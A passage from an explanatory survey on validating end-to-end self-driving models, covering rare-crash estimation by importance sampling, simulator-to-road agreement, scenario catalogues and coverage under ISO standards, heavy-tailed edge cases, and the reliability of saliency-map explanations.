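A reproducible crash is more useful to an engineer than a score, because it can be used directly in the next round of testing. It is less useful for approval, because a thousand crashes found by an optimiser could represent a common danger or one that occurs once in a billion miles. A search that finds no crashes may also just have been a poor one.

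### Estimating how often rare crashes happen

Importance sampling recovers the frequency. Suppose real traffic produces an encounter *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and engineers want the probability *P* that an encounter ends in a crash. They draw *n* encounters from a different distribution *q*, in which dangerous ones are common, and correct for having done so:

*P̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

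*I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the encounter ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The fraction *p*/*q* is the weight, so if *q* makes an encounter a thousand times more common than it really is, a crash in it has a weight of one thousandth.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a dangerous cut-in, the model crashes in 1% of those, and it never crashes otherwise, so *P* is one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate *P* to within roughly 10%. If *q* makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, each of those gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 20,000 simulated encounters, 10,000 are dangerous and about 100 end in a crash, so *P̂* = 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is again one in a million. This gives the same precision with one five-thousandth as many encounters.

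The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the danger is. Suppose the model also crashes in one ordinary encounter in a million, perhaps because of glare from low sun on wet asphalt. The true rate is then two in a million. But the 20,000 runs contain only 10,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 99% chance that none of them shows the second fault and the engineers report an estimate that looks precise but is half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single such crash has a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate to roughly 100 in a million. The estimator is right on average over many repetitions, but that doesn't help engineers who run the test only once.

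This matters more for an end-to-end model than for a planner that receives a list of objects. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes earlier applications to lane changes and car-following, where the danger depends on a few positions and speeds. A network that takes pixels as input can also fail because of light, paint or reflections, and a *q* that only makes other drivers more aggressive does not make those failures any more common in simulation.

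Long encounters can make the estimate unreliable even when the danger is known, because the weight is a product over every time step. If *p*/*q* is 1.2 at each of 100 steps, the final weight is about 80 million, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues addressed this with a method they called dense reinforcement learning. They cut the uneventful moments out of the training data, joined up the critical ones, and trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when these mattered. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, and tried it with a real vehicle on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

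If that speed-up applied to the 294 million miles without a death that a developer needs at the 2026 rate, the distance would shrink to between 2,940 and 294,000 miles. But the saving applies only inside the simulated traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common on real roads as in *p*, the estimated rate of crashes from them will be a third of the true rate, however many simulations the engineers run. They have to learn those frequencies from road data, where dangerous events are rare.

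Later work has concentrated on modelling dangerous traffic better. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) trains a normalising flow on risky events in recorded driving. This type of network generates samples and gives the probability of each one, so engineers can sample whole sequences of dangerous behaviour and still calculate the weights. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can expose failures, and adds a map of risk around the car to guide the learning.

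### From the simulator to the road

Some of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the images. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested UniAD on real camera images and on renderings of the same situations from four neural simulators. UniAD's trajectory error was 0.76 metres on the real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres on the renderings. The difference is small with the best simulator, but the worst raises the error by about half, and a tester would wrongly attribute that increase to the model.

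NVIDIA researchers have compared whole drives. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, took 138 real intersection events and ran the same driving model through simulated reconstructions of them. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle and how well the car kept to the centre of its lane. On both measures, the real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9. They then used 781 further simulated events to sharpen the real-world average:

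estimate = average of (*F* − β*G*) over the paired events + average of β*G*′ over the extra ones

*F* is the real result, *G* the simulated result for the same event, *G*′ the result of a simulation with no real counterpart, and β a factor fitted to the data. The real events correct the simulator's bias, and the simulated ones reduce the noise. For closest distance, the 138 real events combined with simulation gave an estimate as precise as 807 real events would have given alone.

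This is the best evidence here that simulation can replace some road testing, but it covers only averages in ordinary driving. Luo and colleagues write that they did not address rare, extreme results, which are what matter for deaths. Each reconstruction also started from the drive it was compared with, which makes agreement easier. Agreement varies with the task too. When they tried the method on a walking robot, the raw correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07.

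A harder test is whether a better score means better driving in a place the simulator did not copy. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested two versions of a published model, ReCogDrive, in a full-size car. Extra training had raised the second version's NAVSIM score from 0.861 to 0.904. Neither version finished the 144-metre main route in any of its six drives, because both headed for the inner kerb of a curve and the safety driver had to step in. But the version with the higher score got further in all six pairs of drives, by 10.4 metres on average. The simulator had ranked the two versions correctly, but its scores did not show that both would fail on the same bend. Neither had been trained on data from that car, so a properly adapted model might have done better.

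Rankings become less dependable when the models differ more. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, ran models from several design families on NAVSIM and three neural simulators, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. HUGSIM's score multiplies route completion by an average of safety and comfort scores, as *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains. All scores here are out of 100:

| Model | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
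|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 33.1 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 77.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 90.7 | 46.0 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 37.7 | 18.2 | 11.2 |

Among these six, the rank correlation is −0.6 between NAVSIM and AlpaSim, and only 0.2 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive for eight other models, so agreement depends heavily on which models and simulators one compares. Scores also depend on the set-up. Yin and colleagues report 50.4 for DrivoR on AlpaSim, while Gao and colleagues report 34.9. Yin and colleagues used the better of two controllers for each model, which may account for part of the difference.

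Training also explains some of the score differences in the table, because py123d_garage and Lao Siji had been trained on AlpaSim scenes. Yin and colleagues show how much such training can raise a score. In AlpaSim the other cars replay their recordings and don't slow down when the tested car brakes, so a model that brakes cautiously gets hit from behind. Their model first scored 61.1, driving from simplified images. After further training with replayed traffic, which added less than 1% to its training steps, it scored 89.3, but its HUGSIM score fell by 4.5 points. Some of the gain came from learning about highways, which the earlier training had lacked, and some probably came from learning to drive among cars that never react, which is of no use on a real road.

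Developers can limit this problem by keeping the test that decides whether to accept a new model separate from the training process. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, a test in a city not used in training accepted 11 of 12 real improvements from one driving model to another and none of 59 changes for the worse. When the training process used its own judge to decide, it kept some versions that drove worse.

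### Neuron coverage as a measure of enough testing

None of these methods determines when to stop testing. Programmers testing ordinary software often measure what share of the code their tests run, and in 2017 DeepXplore proposed an equivalent for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the number of neurons that at least one test activates, divided by the number of neurons in the network. In the usual definition, a neuron counts as activated when its value is above zero. DeepTest used this measure to guide its search, combining image changes in ways that activated more neurons. Unlike a behavioural test, measuring neuron coverage requires access to the network's internal values.

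The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. If no test has run a line of code, the tests could not have found an error it may contain. But a neuron takes part in many computations, and activating it once tests very few of them. Full neuron coverage is also too easy to reach. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits, with small random values filled in, were enough.

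Researchers responded with finer measures. One such measure divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding about such measures in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron coverage and several of its refinements with the number of faults that sets of tests found in image classifiers, and concluded that coverage was "not a good indicator of fault detection".

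*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) identified the pathways through a network that mattered most to its failures, and found that tests which activated more of them failed more often. This could help engineers choose which tests to run first, but not decide when they have run enough, because a set of tests can activate every identified pathway and still leave out a situation in which the car will crash.

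## The case for covering the range of driving situations

Engineers can also decide when to stop testing by counting driving situations instead of neurons. They define where the car will drive, list what can happen there and test a representative set. Scenario coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests represent, by some stated measure. Outsiders can check the list for gaps, which they can't do with a mileage total. For example, a regulator can object if the list contains no motorcycles.

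The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) argues against relying on mileage. A car that drives further will probably meet more varied conditions, but its mileage does not show that it can handle factors it has yet to meet. Engineers can also reuse a catalogue of scenarios after a software update by running the same scenarios on the new version.

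### One cut-in at three levels of detail

The catalogue starts from the operational design domain, which under the Japanese framework should specify at least the road types, lane layouts, speeds and environmental conditions. A word like "rain" is too vague for this framework, so engineers have to translate it into physical effects such as weaker sensor signals and less grip.

Nobody can list every combination of weather and traffic, so the framework sorts disturbances by whether they affect what the car perceives, what it has to decide or how it responds to control. For traffic, it combines four kinds of road with the car's own manoeuvre and the position and behaviour of another vehicle. This gives 58 combinations, including a cut-in on an ordinary stretch of road.

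Engineers then add detail in steps, using levels that *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane pulls in just ahead of the automated car." Experts can discuss a list of these descriptions and notice which situations are missing.

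A logical scenario replaces a verbal description with ranges of values. In the Japanese framework's scenario for a system that keeps its lane at up to 60 km/h, the automated car's speed ranges from 20 to 60 km/h, the speed difference between the two cars from 0 to 40 km/h, and the gap between them from 0 to 60 metres. The other car moves sideways at up to 3 metres per second. The road is straight and flat, with good grip.

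A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity. For example, the automated car is driving at 60 km/h when a car doing 30 km/h cuts in 25 metres ahead, moving sideways at 2 metres per second. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a concrete scenario with an added pass/fail criterion a test case.

The framework bases its criterion on a model of a competent and careful human driver, who starts to slow 0.75 seconds after judging that there is a hazard and brakes at up to 0.774 g. In the example, the gap shrinks by about 6.3 metres during the delay and another 4.6 metres under full braking. A gap of 10 metres would therefore be too short even if the driver recognised the cut-in instantly. At 25 metres the driver would have more than enough room, so a collision there counts as a failure. The framework concentrates tests near the boundary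 between avoidable and unavoidable collisions and runs fewer further away. Where a collision is unavoidable, the system must keep trying to avoid it.

The four numbers do not fully specify the motion. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that specify only such attributes from those that specify every trajectory. The Japanese procedure specifies the rest with simple assumptions, such as that the other car reaches its full sideways speed instantly.

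### ISO 34502 and ISO 21448

Two international standards organise this work. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes how to derive the tests. Engineers first set safety objectives, such as performance at least as good as a reference driver's, or a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour. They then define the relevant space of scenarios and look for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Any scenario with at least one risk factor counts as critical. From the critical scenarios, engineers choose a set of tests that covers the space, set concrete values for each test and assign it to a simulator, a test track or a road.

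ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways, so a robotaxi company can't simply follow it in a city. The Japanese framework extends a similar method to ordinary roads and covers cyclists and pedestrians.

ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) published the same year, deals with dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition. The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

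| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles an ordinary cut-in | Engineers know that it brakes late for a short cut-in |
| **Unknown** | An unusual lorry that nobody tested, which the car would handle | A road sign that nobody knows will make the car brake |

Engineers reduce known hazards by changing the system and search for unknown ones by testing. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so a few unknown scenarios could account for most of the risk.

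For these, the standard calls for statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists exploration in real traffic and long-term fleet tests among the recommended methods. A catalogue can therefore reduce the mileage needed but not eliminate it, and the calculation of failure-free miles still applies to whatever the catalogue does not cover. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that the standard leaves "hazardous behaviour" ambiguous, which makes the criterion for acceptable risk ambiguous too, so two companies could both report meeting it and mean different things.

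### Ranges, combinations and exposure

A coverage percentage means little unless it is clear what it is a percentage of. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) states that 100% coverage should be achievable in practice. This rules out counting every concrete scenario, because a continuous range of speeds alone produces infinitely many scenarios. Engineers usually divide each range into intervals or pick a few values from it.

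Suppose a logical scenario has ten parameters, such as speed, gap, rain and sun angle, and engineers choose five values for each. Testing every combination takes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs, or about 18.6 years at one minute each. Covering each parameter's range takes only five runs, the first with every parameter at its lowest value, the second with every parameter at its next value, and so on. But those five runs never combine heavy rain with a low speed.

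Pairwise testing is a compromise that covers every combination of values for each pair of parameters, without testing every combination of all ten. The ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so at least 25 runs are necessary.

A simple construction needs 45 runs. A standard table of 25 runs covers every value pair for six parameters. Engineers can give the other four parameters the same values as the first four. Each copy then always equals its original, so 20 more runs are needed to cover the pairs in which they differ. In each of these runs, the first four parameters share one value and their copies share a different one.

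| Coverage target | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Every value of each parameter | 5 |
| Every pair of values | between 25 and 45 |
| Every combination of three values | at least 125 |
| Every combination of all ten | 9,765,625 |

The 45 runs are far fewer than testing every combination would take, and they will expose any fault that depends on only one or two of the chosen values. But a model might fail only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the car cutting in is white. The tests will have included every pair of these conditions, but perhaps never all three together. The 45 runs can cover at most 5,400 of the 15,000 possible combinations of three values, or 36%. They also miss faults that occur between the chosen values or depend on an eleventh parameter. Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that combinatorial selection generates test cases systematically but lacks a way to determine a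 meaningful test coverage.

Counting combinations also gives a rare cut-in the same weight as a common one. Exposure-weighted coverage adds up how often the tested situations occur in traffic. The Japanese carmakers estimate these frequencies from recorded vehicle paths. For cut-ins, they found that the speed difference depends on the automated car's speed and is correlated with the gap, so they model speed difference and gap together. Sideways speed is nearly independent of both, so they can estimate its frequency separately and multiply it in. Combinations whose frequency is above a threshold, which depends partly on what society will accept, count as "reasonably foreseeable" and belong in the tests.

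Measuring coverage by exposure directs effort to what cars will meet, but a high percentage can leave many events untested. If tests cover 99% of cut-ins by exposure and a car meets one cut-in every ten miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would meet about 4,000 cut-ins of untested kinds each week. It is also hard to find out how often each kind of event occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can collect representative data. They want to compress each drive into a sequence of manoeuvres with fitted curves, but in 2024 it was still an open question how best to represent the joint frequencies.

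### Checking the catalogue against accidents

The Japanese carmakers also checked whether real accidents fitted their 58 combinations. In Japanese data from 2018 and 2019, 99.89% of about a million accident scenes between vehicles fitted. One accident can yield several scenes because the automated car could take the place of either vehicle. On German motorways, about 90% of 7,567 accidents fitted, and most of the rest involved illegal behaviour such as wrong-way driving, or obstacles and animals on the road. Only 6 of the 16 categories in an American list of highway crash types fitted.

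The Japanese figure is good evidence that the catalogue has no large gap in its coverage of ordinary interactions between vehicles. It is much weaker evidence that a car has been tested thoroughly, because the categories are very broad. In almost half of the scenes, which all fall into one category, both vehicles are travelling straight ahead in the same direction and are not at an intersection. A rear-end crash in fog and one caused by a sudden stop in sunshine both count as covered, even if nobody has tested the car in fog.

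### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A catalogue drawn from recordings will lack some types of event, and engineers can estimate how often a car will meet one of them. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If a sample has *n* events and *N*₁ types appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is:

probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded events into types, and 40 types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next event is of a new type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so about four of the next 1,000 events should be of types missing from the catalogue. This estimate comes from treating each recorded event in turn as if it had come last. Exactly 40 of them would have been of a type not seen in the other 9,999.

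The general formula in *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) also covers types that are rare in the sample but not absent. If another 25 types appear twice, the share of future events whose type appears at most once in the recordings is about (40 + 2 × 25)/10,000, or 0.9%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on this idea for machine-learning systems that process sensor data. Because a single example is rarely enough for reliable performance, it estimates how much of a system's future use will fall in states with too few examples. The same reasoning applies to a driving model's training data, although the paper's own application is not driving.

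*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies a related method to driving data. It treats categories of traffic scenario as the coupons in the coupon collector's problem, which is to calculate how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. Engineers add a hypothetical category with frequency *p* and calculate how many recorded scenarios they would need to be confident of having seen it and all the others. If they have that many, they can claim that the data include every category more common than *p*.

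The calculation for a single category is the same as for failure-free miles. A sample of 10,000 events will include a given category with 95% confidence if that category makes up at least 0.03% of traffic. Rarer categories may be missing, and together they can matter. The 0.4% in the example could consist of several hundred categories that each account for one event in 100,000. Good-Turing estimates this combined share, while the coupon calculation only limits how common any one missing category can be.

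Both estimates assume that future events come from the same traffic as the recorded ones, so a sample from Phoenix can't be used to estimate what is missing for a snowy city. They also depend on how finely people divide the events, which has no effect on how safe the car is. With only 58 types, every type in a large sample may appear more than once, and the Good-Turing estimate then falls to zero. If engineers also record the colour of every car and the exact angle of the sun, almost every event becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100%.

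### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that developers can work through the rare situations one at a time. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it might not work if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a large share of them belongs to types that are each extremely rare.

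Two invented cases show the difference. In both, a car starts out with one dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles, and engineers permanently fix each type as soon as it occurs. In the first case, there are 100 types, each occurring once per million miles. After 5 million miles, engineers will have fixed about 99 of them, and less than 1% of the original danger will remain. In the second case, there are a million types, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. After 5 million miles, engineers will have fixed about 500 types, five times as many as in the first case, but 99.95% of the danger will remain.

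The Good-Turing estimate can help to tell these cases apart. If almost every surprise in a long record is the first of its type, the next one probably will be too. But the estimate again depends on who defines the types, and much of the disagreement with Koopman is about whether one fix can cover many types. Koopman himself wrote that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. If a model has learned to avoid any large object in its lane, it does not need separate fixes for a sofa and a mattress.

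The answer in the carmakers' framework is roughly that a situation can disturb driving in only a finite number of physical ways, even if the number of situations is infinite. That is a reasonable basis for a catalogue, but the framework excludes unforeseeable events from its evaluation and leaves developers to collect them after launch, so its evaluation omits some of the rare events that worry Koopman.

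Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, acknowledges much of the problem. Its *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* argues from a simplified mathematical model that heavy-tailed situations slow down learning from data, and conjectures that deep networks fare even worse. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), written by the company's leaders, calls scaling up data and models useful but too slow to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous scenarios. It proposes separating the work of finding failures from the work of fixing them, and uses an AI agent called Meteor to help. Finding failures faster would help greatly if each one led engineers to a whole class of failures, but the task would remain hopeless if the million types really need a million separate fixes.

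Waymo's record is also a partial answer to the concern about rare situations that nobody listed, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they drive. This is consistent with Koopman's argument against fixing failures one by one, because Waymo's cars may do well by generalising. The trouble at freeway construction closures in 2026 also suggests that new conditions can still cause unexpected problems.

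Koopman's later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance, in which a person helps the car from a distance, the "unlikely hero", and says the industry needs to get serious about how well it works. A remote helper could deal with a situation missing from every catalogue, but only if the car requests help in time, which it may not do if its model confidently misreads the scene.

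### Human categories and the network's input

All of these methods assume that the tested cases represent others in the same category. This is often reasonable for a modular planner, because a few numbers for speed, gap and sideways motion describe most of its input.

An end-to-end model receives camera images, and the four numbers that define the cut-in scenario leave most of the content of those images unspecified. A white car cutting in against a bright sky and a dark one cutting in under the shade of a bridge could share the same entry in the catalogue. The Japanese simulation procedure for cut-ins specifies the other car as a rectangle 1.9 metres wide and 5.3 metres long. Elsewhere, the framework includes camera problems such as overexposure, low contrast and objects hidden from view, but it derives these from the physics of the camera, and a network can also be sensitive to a colour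 or texture that the camera has recorded perfectly.

The road sign example in ISO 21448 illustrates the mismatch. A person compiling a catalogue would probably file that moment under undisturbed driving, because nothing was in the way, but the braking system classified it with moments when a vehicle is ahead. Grouping recordings automatically does not necessarily solve this. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that the coverage of such methods depends on whether the chosen numerical features are complete. If the features are only speeds and distances, the groups will not reflect any other differences between recordings.

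Metamorphic tests that vary the colours, background or lighting of one concrete scenario can show whether the model behaves consistently within a category. If it brakes at clearly different moments, engineers can split the category. But they still have to think of what to vary, and every added parameter multiplies the number of combinations.

ISO 34502 acknowledges that its scenario-based analysis deliberately leaves out the weaknesses of particular machine-learning algorithms, which is why people can reuse a catalogue of scenarios for different systems. It leaves those weaknesses to an analysis that starts from the system itself. An end-to-end model has few readable parts to start from, so that analysis is hard to do without looking inside the network.

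## The case for explaining decisions with heat maps and altered images

Engineers can try to explain a finished model's individual decisions without working out what goes on inside the model. Some methods need only inputs and outputs. For example, an engineer can cover the pedestrian in the camera image, run the model again and see whether it still brakes. Other methods use gradients, which require the model's weights but no knowledge of what they mean. Both kinds of method produce post-hoc explanations, which are explanations for a model that wasn't built to be interpretable.

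These methods work on a model that already drives well, so developers don't have to trade driving quality for readability. A single picture can also reveal a shortcut that doesn't show up in thousands of good test results, such as a steering network responding to the clouds.

### How a gradient heat map works

Let *S*(*x*) be one of the network's outputs, such as the braking command, for an image *x*. The gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ measures how much *S* would change if pixel *i* became slightly brighter. Software can calculate this gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, then colour the image by these values to make a heat map, also called a saliency map.

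Small changes can be misleading. Suppose a network brakes harder as the brake light ahead gets brighter, and reaches full braking when the light is at half brightness. With the light fully on, dimming it slightly makes no difference, so the gradient is zero even though the light is the only reason for braking. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image *x̄*, often a black one, and adding up the gradients as the real image fades in:

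IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 2 during the first half of the fade, as braking rises from 0 to 1, and 0 after that. The integral is 1, so the light gets full credit. Across the whole image, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real image and the baseline. But the map depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, *x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black parts of a car get no score however strongly the network responds to them.

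Grad-CAM produces a coarser heat map from the feature maps in an image network's last convolutional layer. These are small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the output over that map, adds up the results and keeps only the positive values.

Researchers still use these methods on current driving models. *TuringPAI* (2026) applied integrated gradients to the trajectories of two versions of a vision-language-action model, across seven cameras, and showed maps for one left turn by day and one by night. One version's map highlighted a vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly. The paper says only that this may indicate an additional visual cue, and two scenes could not support a much stronger claim.

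### NVIDIA's test of PilotNet

PilotNet was a small end-to-end network that NVIDIA trained to steer a car from a single front camera. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes a heat-map method fast enough to run while such a network is driving. The method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, and multiplies the two point by point. It repeats this until it gets back to the camera image, so a region stays bright only if it was active in every layer. The method doesn't use gradients, and one map took 2.0 milliseconds, against 24.6 for an older method that gave similar pictures.

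The maps for PilotNet looked sensible. They highlighted lane lines, the bases of cars and, on a road without markings, the grass verge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the researchers knew, the training data had never included that kind of vehicle. They did not highlight a crosswalk line running across the road.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, then checked whether the highlighted areas controlled the steering. They selected the pixels above a brightness threshold in the map, widened this area by 30 pixels, and shifted it sideways without moving the rest of the image. In separate tests, they shifted only the background or the whole image. Across 200 images, the median steering change from shifting the highlighted area was nearly as large as from shifting the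 whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

This was an intervention, which many published heat maps lack. It is good evidence that the highlighted area, including its 30-pixel border, usually contained most of what PilotNet steered by. But it doesn't show whether each object in that area mattered, since the lane lines could have accounted for the whole effect while the construction vehicle had none. A median would also hide a handful of images in which the background controlled the steering.

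Another problem is that VisualBackProp ignores fully connected layers, and PilotNet uses three of them to turn the output of its convolutional layers into a steering command. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) concludes that the method can't really be said to find the regions that contribute to the output. Replacing the weights in those three layers with random numbers would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the heat map unchanged.

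### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of several image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. The largest network, Inception v3, was trained on photographs, and the smaller ones classified pictures of digits and clothes.

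Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers took the signs of the scores into account. When they did, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after many layers had been randomized.

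In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image of a zero, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network, produces images strikingly similar to these heat maps. This is a particular problem for driving because the sharp edges in a road scene are mostly lane lines, kerbs and the outlines of vehicles, so a map that merely traced edges would seem to show where a careful driver looks.

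*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the sanity check depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, even a random network's map may highlight it. When the pictures contained two objects, guided backpropagation highlighted the one that determined the label and passed the test.

The outcome of the test also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scrambled three object detectors and judged by eye how four kinds of map responded. They used 15 detections for each combination of detector and map. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method, while Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients and 1 with guided backpropagation. The images were everyday photographs, not driving scenes, but the results are uneven enough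 that a developer can't rely on a test that someone else ran on another network.

### Later tests on driving networks

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested whether a steering network relies on the same parts of a simulated image as of the matching real one. Equal outputs can't establish this. The team's software searches for a small change to the pixels that would shift the steering output by a set amount, and a heat map shows where the pixels had to change.

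Scrambling the steering network's weights lowered the heat map's rank correlation with the original from 1.00 to 0.56, with a low of 0.44 along the way. So the map depends on what the network learned, but much of its pattern comes from the image and the network's architecture.

They also tested the map on two copies of the network that they had retrained to steer by known cues. The first copy steered by a small patch in the top left of the image, and the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering angle. The second copy ignored the patch and used the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance for the first copy, and 0.7 times as much for the second.

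That is the best evidence here that a heat map can expose a shortcut when the steering looks right. But the patch covered 4.9% of the frame, so it received only about 17% of the map's total weight. The other 83% fell on parts of the image that this copy almost ignored. An engineer would probably notice the patch, but might also conclude that the network was using the road.

Safaei and colleagues used their maps to measure how far each network's evidence shifted between real and simulated images, then repeated the measurement with plain gradient maps. The two sets of measurements had a rank correlation of 0.87 for a network that finds the drivable area, but only 0.13 for the steering network. Two reasonable methods can therefore give nearly unrelated results for the same model, and the maps alone don't show which is right.

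Covering parts of the image avoids gradients altogether. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, did this for three end-to-end planners, UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD, which each use six cameras. The method divides the images into small regions and searches for a set *R* with a high value of:

*F*(*R*) = −*a* × ‖*ŷ*(only *R*) − *ŷ*‖ + *b* × ‖*ŷ*(all but *R*) − *ŷ*‖

Here *ŷ* is the original trajectory, and the other two are the trajectories the planner produces when it is given only *R* or everything except *R*. The first term rewards regions that are enough to reproduce the plan, and the second rewards regions that are needed to reproduce it. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the two terms.

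Yang and colleagues then used the maps to warn of bad plans. A plan was more likely to be bad when it depended heavily on a few small regions or on one camera. A score based on the maps rated a plan that would hit something as riskier than one that wouldn't about 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 64% for scores based on the number and layout of nearby objects. This may be a more dependable use of heat maps than showing them to people, because nobody has to interpret them. But the test was open-loop, and each map took between three and 21 minutes to produce, so explaining one second of UniAD's driving would take three and a half hours if the planner updated ten times a second.

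Covering a region also creates an image unlike the images the model was trained on. If the plan changes, the cause may be the missing car or the grey shape covering it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews tests that score maps by removing the highlighted pixels. It reports that the results depend on what replaces the pixels and how large the removed pieces are, and cites a benchmark in which several methods did little better than a random ranking. Yang and colleagues' maps do well on such a test, but the search that produces them optimises much the same quantity, with the same masking.

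### Attention maps

Many networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each location in the image a weight that controls how much information from there the network passes on. The weights add up to 1, so they can be used directly as a heat map. They may seem more trustworthy than a map calculated afterwards because the network uses them to produce its output.

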